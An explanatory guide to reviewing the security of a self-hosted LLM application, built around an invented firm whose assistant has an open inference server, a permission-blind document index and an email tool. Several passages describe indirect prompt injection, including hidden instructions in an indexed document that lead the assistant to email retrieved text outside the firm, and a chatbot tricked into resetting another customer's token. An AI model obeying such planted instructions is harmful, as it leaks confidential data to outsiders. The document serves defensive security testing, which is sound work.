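# Writing a security review of a self-hosted LLM application: scope, architecture, findings, severity and mitigation

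## What a security review of a self-hosted LLM application covers

A security review of a self-hosted LLM application is a written judgement on how someone could attack the application, how serious each weakness is and whether the fixes work. The reviewer needs permission from the system owner, the organisation that runs the application. A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. An LLM application is the software around such a model, and it is self-hosted when the system owner runs it on machines it controls or rents.

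### The parts of the application

An employee's question passes through most of the parts. The employee opens the front end, a web page, and signs in through the login system, which identifies them. The application then searches the document index, which stores passages from the organisation's files, for those that resemble the question. Most indexes measure resemblance using embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for passages on similar subjects. The application combines the best matches with the question and the system prompt (the developers' standing instructions), and sends the result to the inference server.

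The inference server is the program that loads the model files and answers requests to the model. The most important of these files contain the weights, which are numbers set during training. Some applications also give the model tools, which are functions it can call to act outside the conversation, such as looking up a calendar entry. The model may then reply with a request to run a tool, in which case the application runs it and passes the result back to the model. When the exchange is finished, the application saves it with the other stored conversations.

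A review has to cover all of these parts because the harm a model's output can do depends on the application. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that text which is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous if the model is allowed to write to a database. They trace most LLM weaknesses to the way information and privileges move between parts. Reviewers use the term "trust boundary" for a line where data or requests cross between parts with different owners, privileges or reliability.

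### What self-hosting leaves to the owner

When an organisation rents access to a model over the internet, the provider issues the keys, patches the inference server, limits how many requests each customer may send and watches for abuse. An organisation that hosts the model itself has to supply its own security, including logins, network limits, updates and logs.

One flaw in Milvus, a database for document indexes, involves three of these duties. OSV's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that versions of Milvus before 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 opened a network port by default that could let an outsider bypass the login. It rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026), the US government's record of the same flaw, classes it as missing authentication for a critical function. An owner who had already closed that port to other machines was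 at much less risk. All other owners had to learn of the flaw and install the new version themselves, because they had no provider to do it for them.

Inference servers carry a similar risk. *OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10, Translated for Self-Hosted AI*, an article by a hobbyist who runs models at home, warns that a stranger who finds an open inference server can use its computing power for free until none is left for the owner.

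Logging is the easiest duty for owners to put off, because the application works without it. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, advises logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Attackers usually need several tries, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first sign of an attack. Like the stored conversations, these logs will contain any confidential text that staff enter or the application retrieves from the index, so the reviewer should check who can read them as well as whether they exist.

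### The running example

An invented engineering firm will serve as the example from here on. Its staff put questions to an assistant through a web front end. The firm's own inference server runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights for others to download. A document index holds passages from the firm's shared files, and a tool lets the assistant send email. The review produces three findings, each of them a single weakness with its evidence, impact, severity and recommended fix:

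- Finding A: the inference server answers any machine on the office network without a login.
- Finding B: the document index returns passages from files that the asking user may not open.
- Finding C: instructions hidden in an indexed document lead the assistant to email retrieved text outside the firm.

A reviewer of ordinary web software would recognise Findings A and B, a missing login and a missing permission check. The index makes B easy to overlook because the program that builds it often runs under an account that can read every folder, and similarity search returns the closest passages regardless of who is asking. Unless each passage keeps the permissions of its source file and the search applies them, a junior employee's question about pay can bring back a line from the directors' salary file.

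Checks of this kind are hard to get right even for developers who know they need them. Open WebUI, a self-hosted AI platform, had added permission checks on its document collections, but Vulners' *CVE-2026-54019 Open WebUI* reports that, before version 0.9.6, users could still bypass them when the platform ran with one particular Milvus setting. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training firm, explains that the same leak can occur when someone indexes a shared drive that was already open to too many people. In that case the search works as intended, and the drive's permissions need fixing. A reviewer who finds a salary figure in an answer has to establish which of these faults produced it.

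Finding C has no close equivalent in older software.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it directly into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result that the application adds to the model's input. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply, even though the candidate has no access to the system.

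Security staff tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a surname box, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by separating the data from the command, so the database never executes the data.

David C argues that no such cure exists for a language model, because the model receives the system prompt, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a likely next token from that sequence, and nothing in the computation reserves some tokens for instructions and others for data. A developer can label a passage as data, but the label is itself a string of tokens. It makes the model less likely to obey the passage but cannot rule that out.

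Developers can train a model to give their instructions priority, mark external text clearly, or run a detector over incoming documents. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but is warier of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly. He concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Because some risk will remain after any fix to the model or its prompt, the review has to establish what an attacker could reach through a successful injection.

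David C suggests assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. For the engineering firm, that means asking what a stranger could do with the document index and an outgoing email account. HackerDNA's guide describes a quick design check, which the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". An assistant is in danger when it can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside, and the firm's assistant does all three. The hidden instructions stay in the index until someone removes them, and can affect any employee whose question retrieves the document containing them.

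### How a review differs from other assessments

Several other kinds of assessment overlap with a security review, and a system owner may believe that an earlier assessment has made the review unnecessary.

An automated scan looks for open ports and compares software versions with lists of known flaws. It takes little effort, and most reviewers run one. In the example, it would probably detect the open inference server in Finding A. It would probably miss Finding B, because detecting that requires two accounts with different rights and some knowledge of who should see which file.

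A test for harmful content checks whether the model will produce text that its developers meant it to refuse, such as abuse or dangerous advice. Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its safety policies in this way. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish between attacks that only draw out unsafe text and attacks that change what the application does. Finding C is the second kind. The stolen email could contain only harmless remarks about bridge bearings, so a model with a perfect score for refusing harmful requests could still send it.

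A compliance audit checks an organisation's controls against a law, a contract or a standard. The engineering firm could pass one because it has a sound written policy on file access, even though its index does not enforce that policy. A security reviewer tests what the index returns when a particular user asks a particular question.

### What the finished report contains

The report has two sets of readers: managers who must decide what to fix and pay for, and engineers who must reproduce each weakness and repair it. It therefore normally includes:

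- a short summary of the main risks and the decisions they call for
- the written permission for the review, the systems in scope, the dates and the rules of engagement (the agreed terms of testing)
- a description of the application, with its versions and trust boundaries
- the methods, including which accounts and what access the reviewer had
- the findings, each with its evidence, impact, severity and recommended fix
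- the severity rationale for each finding, meaning the reasons for its rating in enough detail for another reviewer to dispute them
- the state of each fix, the result of any retest and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the fix
- a statement of what the reviewer did not test, and why.

The last item is the easiest to leave out. Respan, a company that sells testing software for AI agents, advises reviewers to label untested categories as untested and never count them as passed. The advice suits Respan's business, but it is right, because a reader who sees no finding about the origin of the model files will otherwise assume that someone checked them.

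### The OWASP list as a checklist

A reviewer needs a list of what to test in order to know what has not been tested. Reviewers usually use the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on application security. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026. The last column of the table below summarizes Respan's account of the entries.

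| 2026 number | Category | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaching a channel that nobody authorised, logs and tool calls included |
| LLM03 | Excessive Agency | 6 | Damaging actions made possible by too many functions, permissions or freedoms |
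| LLM04 | Supply Chain | 3 | Compromised or misdescribed models, data and software from elsewhere |
| LLM05 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Corrupted data or weights that plant bad behaviour |
| LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use that exhausts capacity or money, or lets an attacker copy the model |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong output credible enough for a person or program to act on |
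| LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | Disclosure of instructions, policy text or tool descriptions meant to stay hidden |
| LLM09 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the document index and its similarity search |
| LLM10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Model output passing unchecked into a browser, database or other program |

Earlier editions ranked the categories by a vote among practitioners. For 2026 the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs, a security company, that the team built classifiers to read the records, 6,639 of which had enough detail to categorize. The vote counted for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for about 25%. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the project gave the vote more weight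 because it did not want one year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

The most informative differences between the vote and the incident record concerned prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams "fight injection hard", so few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the counts cannot confirm it because they would look much the same if victims seldom noticed or reported injections. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, and it finished seventh, though different weights would have changed the order.

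So a category's rank combines opinion and frequency across the whole industry, while a severity rating has to describe a particular weakness in a particular system. Invicti notes that weaknesses within Hidden Context Exposure range from informational to critical, depending on what the disclosure makes possible. Improper Output Handling ranks last, yet according to Respan it can let an attacker run code on the owner's servers. HackerDNA's guide attributes the low rank to web developers already knowing how to fix it. Prompt injection's rank of first is therefore not a reason to rate Finding C as critical.

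Some weaknesses also fit several categories, or none very well. Finding C involves prompt injection, excessive agency and the disclosure of sensitive information. Finding A doesn't fit well anywhere, because although an open inference server can lead to unbounded consumption, the fault is a missing login, and the list concentrates on risks specific to LLMs. A reviewer also needs a checklist for ordinary web and network security. OWASP advises reading its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications as well when the model can act through tools, as the firm's assistant can.

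The list works well for checking coverage. Respan recommends naming the application feature that makes each of the ten categories reachable, then noting what access a test would need. At the engineering firm, the index makes LLM09 reachable and the email tool makes LLM03 reachable. A reviewer with access only to the chat window cannot examine LLM04, which requires checking where the model files came from and whether anyone verified them.

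The report should also name the edition of the OWASP list, because category numbers change between editions. Finding B's category was *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* in the previous edition and is now LLM09, while LLM08 is now Hidden Context Exposure. Secondary accounts also disagree on the new numbering. SC World's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order in the table above, but Cyber Security News puts Unbounded Consumption tenth, and the hobbyist's article on self-hosting presents the 2025 order as the 2026 order. Giving the category's name with its number and year avoids the problem.

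## Putting scope and authorisation in writing

Many tests in a security review are things an attacker would do. A reviewer who sends requests to an organisation's inference server, or plants a document with hidden instructions in its index, must be able to show that someone with the authority to approve the test did so beforehand. The written authorisation also records which systems, accounts and versions the findings apply to.

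### The established form

The established guide for this paperwork is the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), Special Publication 800-115 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recommends a written plan for every assessment, whether the organisation's own staff or outsiders carry it out. The plan has to answer the five questions in the first column below. The guide predates LLM applications, so the last column adds what these need, drawing mainly on Ajayi's *AI Red Teaming Methodology*, the security company Hacken's method, last updated in October 2026.

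| Question | Established content | Additions for an LLM application |
|---|---|---|
| What is the scope? | Systems to test, systems to leave alone, permitted and prohibited methods | The model, prompts, index and tools, with their versions |
| Who may carry out the assessment? | Authorised assessors, each with their own account | Test accounts for each kind of user |
| What are the logistics? | Hours, locations, equipment and a list of contacts | Limits on the rate and cost of requests |
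| How should the reviewer handle sensitive data? | Rules for storing, sending and deleting it | Which passages and conversations the reviewer may read, and whether any may go to an outside AI service |
| What happens in an incident? | A definition of "incident", and who can stop and restart the tests | Conditions for switching off a tool, and the removal of planted documents |

Scarfone and colleagues want prohibitions that leave no room for interpretation. For example, if a payroll database is too important to risk, the plan should exclude it by name and network address. In an LLM application, an exclusion also has to name the data. Otherwise, a reviewer who never connects to the database could still receive payroll figures from a spreadsheet that the assistant retrieves from the index.

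Some organisations use rules of engagement alongside the plan or instead of it. These contain the same information and also authorise acts that the organisation's policies normally forbid, such as breaking into a system. A reviewer who wants to depart from the rules should get permission from the person who signed them, normally in writing. Scarfone and colleagues also suggest a one- or two-page memo that the reviewer can show to anyone who asks what they are doing. It lists what the reviewer may and may not do, and whom to call.

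The emergency contact has to be able to act during the hours of testing. If the assistant sends email, the contact has to be able to disable the email tool at once. The administrators should know which network addresses the tests will come from, so they can tell the tests from a real attack. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that a reviewer who discovers a real intruder stop work on the affected systems until the organisation has dealt with the intrusion. The plan should state in advance who can allow the work to resume.

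To test for Finding C, the reviewer has to put a document containing hidden instructions into an index, and on the live system any employee's question might retrieve it. Keeping the document in a private folder would not prevent this, because the index ignores folder permissions (Finding B). The test is safest on a separate copy of the application.

### Who can give permission

A signed plan protects the reviewer only if the signatory had the right to permit the tests. In 2019 two employees of the security firm Coalfire Labs, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, went to jail in Iowa after a dispute over whether the signatory had that right.

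The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired DeMercurio and Wynn to attack its computer systems and buildings. They had its written authorisation, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says that the work covered five sites and included a specific request for covert entry after hours. At a different site from the one where they were arrested, a state trooper found them, checked their authorisation and let them continue.

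Late at night, the two men found a door unlocked at the Dallas County Courthouse. They closed it, got past it to document the weakness, set off the alarm and waited. Six officers checked their identities and authorisation and told them they were free to go. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and had them arrested. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that Leonard insisted he controlled the courthouse and nobody else could authorise such work. They were charged with felony burglary, which by their account carried up to seven years in prison. Prosecutors reduced the charge to a misdemeanour and eventually dropped it.

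DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and the sheriff. On 21 January 2026 the two sides agreed to settle for $600,000, according to the testers' lawyer, Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. Diaz calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the Judicial Branch. He adds that the Branch distanced itself from the testers after the arrest, and that legal immunity kept it from being held accountable in court.

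The settlement ended the lawsuit by agreement and didn't decide who may permit a break-in at a county building. That makes it weaker evidence than the testers suggest when they call it confirmation that the Branch had authorised their work. The fullest accounts also come from the testers' side. Still, the testers had written authorisation from their client and were jailed anyway.

Control of an LLM application can be divided in the same way. An IT manager can usually permit tests of the inference server, but the finance department may be responsible for the salary file in the index, and the drawings may belong to a customer who supplied them in confidence. The authorisation should therefore give the signatory's name and job, and the basis of their right to permit each test, such as ownership of the machine or a written delegation from the board. If two departments could claim control, both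 should sign. Scarfone and colleagues recommend involving lawyers in any intrusive test, and note that lawyers can add contract clauses that limit the reviewer's liability or make the client cover it. The Iowa case gives reviewers good reason to ask for such a clause.

### Permissions that self-hosting does not settle

An organisation that hosts its own model controls the software, but other people may have rights over the machines, services and data that the tests affect.

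If the owner rents its servers, the reviewer should check the hosting company's terms first. Scarfone and colleagues advise that when part of a system is on someone else's network, that network's owner must usually consent to the plan in writing. Otherwise the hosting company's security staff may mistake the tests for an attack, and the tests may break its rules. Some hosting companies publish standing permission for certain tests on the machines a customer rents, and the reviewer should file a dated copy with the plan.

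Other tenants are the hosting company's other customers, whose software may run on the same physical computer. A test that floods the owner's inference server with requests could also slow down their applications. Such tests, and any attempt to cross from one tenant's space to another's, belong on the list of exclusions unless the hosting company agrees to them.

Tools raise a similar problem with outside services, because a request from the model may reach a mail provider or a payment company. Ajayi's method requires explicit written permission to test third-party services. A reviewer can often avoid needing it by replacing the tool with a harmless copy that only records the model's requests. But the copy cannot show whether the real system would have carried out those requests, and Ajayi warns against claiming a compromise based on the model's text alone. For an email tool, a reasonable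 middle option is to let it send made-up text to a mailbox that the reviewer has opened for the test.

Reading stored conversations affects the privacy of the people who typed them. Many organisations warn staff that they monitor their systems, but Scarfone and colleagues point out that some do not, and say the legal department should settle any privacy problem before the assessment begins. Staff who have received a general warning may still not expect an outside reviewer to read their questions about sick leave. New accounts with invented conversations are enough for most tests. When the reviewer needs real logs, the owner can search them and hand over only the relevant entries.

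The reviewer's testing tools can also leak this material, because some send the application's answers to a commercial AI model for grading. Ajayi forbids this unless the rules of engagement and the data processing terms both allow it. An owner that hosts its own model to keep its documents in-house will probably want to refuse permission.

Finally, the licence for an open-weight model may prohibit certain uses. A clause against bypassing safety measures, taken literally, could cover a jailbreak test, and the system owner cannot waive it. The reviewer should record the licence's name and version, check it for such clauses, and ask a lawyer or the developer if the wording is unclear. The embedding model may have a separate licence.

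### Estimating the work

*LLMs in Applications*, a test-planning guide from the security consultancy Include Security, explains how a language model changes the time a test needs. Larger applications generally take longer to test, but a model can make a small application slow to test too, because one chat box may give access to many kinds of data and several tools.

The guide's main scoping question is "what can the model access?" Like David C, Include Security assumes that an attacker can reach whatever the model can. The more detailed questions depend on what the application is for:

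- For a support chatbot, what requests can it help with? Does it only quote documentation, or can it also change something, for example by resetting a password?
- For a writing tool, which user data can it read, and is any of that confidential? Does the application mix it with other users' data?
- Where does the output go, and does a browser display it?

Each browser or other program that accepts the model's text without checking it needs tests of its own.

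Include Security illustrates the method with an invented support chatbot that can read public help documents and reset a customer's security token, a secret that could give access to another service. The documents need almost no review because anyone may read them, so most of the time should go on the reset function. The chatbot's system prompt tells it to let customers reset only their own tokens, but in the example one customer gets another's token reset by making the request appear to come from the other customer. Only the prompt enforces this rule, so asking how it was enforced would have pointed to the weakness before any testing.

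Include Security suggests allowing more hours for a model with more access, but gives no figures. HackerOne arranges tests by outside researchers, and its service description, *H1 LLM Application Pentest*, lists what the company needs to know before it calculates the hours. The list includes the number of AI functions, any document retrieval, the number and type of agents, the differences between user roles, the filters in place and the rate limits.

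HackerOne sells a smaller test for applications in which AI is an extra feature and a larger one for applications built around it. The engineering firm might choose the smaller test because its assistant looks like a simple chat page. That test covers prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, but its list omits excessive agency and weaknesses in the index. Testers might still discover Findings B and C, but they would have no time set aside to examine the index or the email tool thoroughly. HackerOne earns more from the larger test. Its full method has 89 test cases with 8 to 15 checks in each, or roughly 700 to 1,300 checks if all apply, so the choice affects the price considerably.

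Testing also takes longer because a model may answer the same question differently each time, so each test needs repeating. If the reviewer runs ten test cases from each of three accounts, with twenty attempts at each, that makes 600 exchanges. These take two and a half hours at fifteen seconds each, or ten hours if the application accepts only one request a minute, plus the time someone needs to read the answers.

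### Fixing or recording the model and its settings

Those 600 exchanges apply to one configuration of the application. If an administrator edits the system prompt after the first 300, the reviewer has two smaller sets of results, each for a different configuration, and may not realise it.

In Ajayi's method, the client supplies the prompts, the sampling settings, and the versions of the model, the embedding model, the filters and any adapter (a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behaviour). The sampling settings control how the inference server chooses each token from the likely candidates. The best known is temperature. At a low temperature the server nearly always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it pick less likely ones more often. An injection that fails every time at one temperature may therefore succeed occasionally at another.

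A model's name is not enough to identify it. Developers may release several versions under one name, and organisations that host models often run a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and may give different answers. The reviewer can identify the exact files by recording a hash of each, a short code calculated from the file's contents that in practice changes whenever the file does. The record should also include the version of the inference server and the template the server uses to mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins.

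Self-hosting makes it easier to keep the model unchanged during the review. A company that rents out access to a model may update it partway through, whereas files on the owner's disk stay the same until somebody replaces them. The document index is harder to keep fixed because staff add and edit files every day. The reviewer can work on a frozen copy or save the retrieved passages with each answer.

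The owner's staff may also change the system with good intentions. Scarfone and colleagues describe administrators who tighten their settings before an assessment and restore the old ones afterwards, and others who want to repair each weakness as soon as they hear of it. The plan should ask staff to delay changes where possible and to record the time of any they have to make. It would be sensible for the engineering firm to close off its inference server as soon as it learns of Finding A, but the report would then have to show which results came before that change.

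### What the law and safe harbors add

Written permission from the right people is a reviewer's main legal protection. Other protections matter when that permission has a gap, or when a researcher examines a system without being asked.

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In May 2022 the Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not bring charges under it for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn primarily to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer. Finding flaws to extort money from the owner does not count.

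The policy restrains only federal prosecutors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that private lawsuits and state anti-hacking laws remained a threat. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* likewise warns that the policy gives researchers no concrete assurance against liability. Even if the policy had existed in 2019, it would not have helped the Coalfire testers, because they faced a burglary charge in Iowa. The department can also revise the policy without a new law, so a reviewer should check the current text, which is in section 9-48.000 of the Justice Manual according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022).

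A written scope can work against a careless reviewer. The department still intends to pursue people who have permission to use one part of a computer but knowingly enter another, such as other users' email. A reviewer who has signed a list of exclusions can hardly claim not to have known about them.

State legislation on AI does not fill the gap. In August 2026, Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for researchers, published *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, a review of ten bills on advanced AI. It found that the bills regulate model developers and that none contains a safe harbor for security research done with AI's help.

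An organisation can also offer a safe harbor for research on its own systems by stating publicly that it authorises good-faith research and will not take legal action over it. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard version for AI research. It covers work such as bypassing a model's safety measures, which older statements about software flaws may not clearly include. Organisations that adopt it also promise researchers limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

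The safe harbor applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. An organisation can waive its own right to sue, but not the rights of its hosting company or mail provider, and it can't control what a prosecutor does. HackerOne's guidance explains that adopting a safe harbor doesn't bring more systems into scope. For the engineering firm, it would mainly reassure strangers who discover a flaw and want to report it. A reviewer the firm hires still needs a signed authorisation.

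In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence. Campaigners have argued since 2020 that it exposes legitimate security work to prosecution. They want the Act to include a statutory defence that a defendant could use in court. In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected proposed amendments because they might give criminals a loophole, according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence, and in May 2026 the government announced that a National Security Bill would update the Act. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called this a turning point, but said the real test was whether the defence would be clear and workable.

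Later that month, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, citing people briefed on the plans, that the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a weakness, before confirming that it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, and they would have to carry out the tests personally. About 300 people hold the accreditation, roughly 0.4% of the sector's workforce. The government reportedly fears that a broader defence would give cover to malicious hackers, and the Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

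If that description is accurate, the defence would be of little use to anyone testing an LLM application uninvited. A researcher could scan for an inference server exposed to the internet but could not send it a question to check whether it answers without a login. The defence would not cover the testing needed to find weaknesses like Findings B and C, which scanning cannot detect. The plans also left open whether a test run by an AI agent would count as carried out by the researcher personally.

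The defence has not yet become law, although an Act with a confusingly similar name has. The National Security (State Threats) Bill became law with Royal Assent on 8 July 2026, according to the government's page *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026). It allows the Home Secretary to designate bodies engaged in state threats, according to the overarching factsheet, and the long title published by the UK Parliament does not mention computer misuse. Martin reports in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that on 9 December 2026 the government was still promising the defence as part of its National Cyber Action Plan, without specifying who would qualify. For now, a reviewer in the UK has to rely on permission from the people who control the systems.

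### Writing the scope statement

The plan sets out what the reviewer may test, and the finished report has to state what the reviewer did test. The two usually differ, perhaps because an account never worked or time ran out. For each part left untested, the report should name it, give the reason and state what readers cannot conclude as a result. An entry such as "Supply chain: out of scope" names the part but leaves out the reason and what it means for the reader's conclusions.

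Areas that the reviewer tested lightly need equal care. An afternoon's work is far too little to support the statement "The email tool is secure." Readers can judge the effort for themselves if the reviewer instead writes, "In four hours, using one staff account, the reviewer did not find a way to make the assistant send email outside the firm."

The statement for the engineering firm might read as follows.

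> The firm owns the application and the inference server. Its managing director, to whom the board has delegated decisions about their security, authorised this review in writing on 2 November 2026. The heads of finance and projects also signed because the document index holds their departments' files. The reviewer worked from 9 to 20 November, between 08:00 and 18:00. On the live system, the reviewer only connected to the inference server from the office network and sent it a few harmless requests. All other tests used a copy of the application's front end, login system, document index and email tool, with invented files and three test accounts with different rights. The copy's email tool could send messages to one address outside the firm, a mailbox the reviewer had opened for the tests. Both systems used the same model files, which the reviewer confirmed by comparing hashes, and the firm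 changed neither system during the tests. An annex lists the hashes, system prompt, sampling settings and software versions. The IT manager was the emergency contact and could disable the email tool at any time. The reviewer agreed to stop and call the IT manager if a message went to any other address, real personal data appeared in a result, the live server became slow for staff, or there were signs of a real intruder. The reviewer did not search the live document index or read stored conversations, because the firm had not told its staff that an outsider might see them. The findings about the index therefore apply to the live system only if its settings match the copy's. The IT manager stated that they do, but the reviewer did not check this. The reviewer did not try to overload the live server, which staff were using, or test the mail provider's systems, for which the firm had no permission,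 so this report gives no opinion on how well either would withstand an attack. The reviewer also had no time to investigate where the model files came from or whether anyone had tampered with them before the firm downloaded them, so the matching hashes do not show that the files are safe.

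## Mapping the architecture and its trust boundaries

A scope statement lists the parts of an application but not the routes data takes between them. Finding C depends on one such route, from a shared folder to a mailbox outside the firm. Before testing, the reviewer therefore maps where data comes from, where it goes and what checks it on the way. This is the first step of threat modelling, which means working out from a system's design what could go wrong with it.

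### The data flow diagram

Most threat modellers draw a data flow diagram. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, list the four kinds of element in its basic form:

- outside parties, which are people or systems that exchange data with the application, such as an employee or a mail provider
- processes, which are programs that act on data, such as the inference server
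- stores, which hold data, such as the document index
- flows, which are arrows between the other elements, each with a label for what it carries.

The reviewer then adds the trust boundaries, usually as dashed lines. Wherever an arrow crosses a boundary, the receiving side needs a basis for trusting what arrives, such as a login or a permission check. A crossing without a check can be acceptable, as with a public web page that needs no login, but the reviewer should be able to explain why.

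The diagram needs enough detail to separate parts that different people control. If the engineering firm drew its assistant as a single box, all three findings would be inside it. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues mapped a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports for them. Their diagram is small enough for one page, with 10 processes (three of which use a language model), 7 stores, 27 flows and 2 outside parties.

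### Building the firm's map

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends starting from existing documentation and following a request through to its response, noting what happens at each step. The engineering firm's two-page design document shows the basic path of an employee's question to the inference server and back, and the reviewer copies that path as a first draft.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns against stopping at the design documents, because they tend to describe a simplified system. The reviewer next reads the configuration, which records which programs are running, under which accounts, and which connections each one accepts. The inference server is set to accept connections from any address without a password or key. Only the application needs to reach this server, but every machine on the office network can, so the reviewer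 has to draw a second arrow into it from that network (Finding A). The configuration also shows that an indexing program runs each night under an account that can read every shared folder.

The code shows what each arrow carries. One function builds the prompt by joining the system prompt, the conversation so far, the five closest passages from the index and the new question. Microsoft regards this step as a separate security boundary because developers make assumptions there about which text to trust and seldom write them down. In the firm's code, the search function receives the question but not the identity of the person asking, so it cannot apply their permissions (Finding B). The code also contains the email tool, which a developer added after writing the design document. It sends messages to any address without asking the employee.

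Interviews can reveal facts that no file records. When the reviewer asks two project managers where the documents in the shared folders come from, they say they save drawings and specifications from clients and subcontractors there every week. The reviewer therefore needs to add these outside authors to the map, since they have no accounts at the firm but their text can enter the model's input after one night. People also tend to describe how a system is meant to work. An administrator may wrongly believe that the index respects folder permissions, so the reviewer should check each such statement against the code or mark it as unconfirmed.

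A reviewer might ask a language model to draw the diagram from the code. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) recalls a student on one of his threat-modelling courses who called such a diagram "pretty good" even though it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed. The boundaries need a person's judgement more than any other part of the diagram, because they depend on who controls what, which code rarely shows.

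The finished map has ten crossings that matter.

| Crossing | What passes | Who controls the content | Check | How the reviewer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to front end | Questions | The employee | Login | Code, and a trial with three accounts |
| Client or subcontractor to shared folders | Documents | The outside author | None on the text; staff choose what to save | Interviews |
| Shared folders to index | The text of every file | Anyone whose file staff save | None; the index drops folder permissions | Settings and code |
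| Index to prompt | The five closest passages | The authors of the files | None; the search ignores who is asking (Finding B) | Code |
| Office network to inference server | Any prompt | Anyone on the network | None (Finding A) | Settings, and a request to the live server |
| Inference server to application | An answer or a request to run a tool | Anyone whose text is in the prompt | The application checks only the format | Code |
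| Email tool to mail provider | An address and a message | Anyone whose text is in the prompt | None on either (Finding C) | Code |
| Application to employee's browser | The answer | Anyone whose text is in the prompt | The page shows plain text only | Code |
| Stored conversations to prompt | Earlier questions, passages and answers | The employee and the authors of the passages | Employees can load only their own | Code; the reviewer read no real conversations |
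| Download site to model files | Weights | The developer and the site | Unknown | Not investigated |

The code and settings come from the test copy, except for the inference server's settings, so the scope statement's caveat about the live index also applies to this table. The last column separates what the reviewer read from what someone told them.

The application's attack surface follows from the table. It is easiest to use when sorted by the position an attacker would need:

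- Someone with no account can try the login page, send the firm a document that staff will save, or tamper with the model files before the firm downloads them.
- Someone with a machine on the office network can also send prompts straight to the inference server, which bypasses the front end, the login and the logs the application keeps.
- Someone with an employee's account can also type into the chat, add files to shared folders and search the index by asking questions.
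- Data can leave through the answer page, the email tool and the inference server's replies.

### Where the model belongs

The review can reasonably place the inference server inside the firm's trust boundary, since the server runs on the firm's own hardware. The text it returns is still untrusted because it depends on everything in the prompt, including passages that a subcontractor wrote.

*Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), an article from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, describes an AI agent (a model that can act through tools) as a process that can also behave as a store, a flow and an actor. The agent may be a trusted insider to one part of the system and a potential attacker to another. Some organisations therefore treat their own agents as insider threats from the start.

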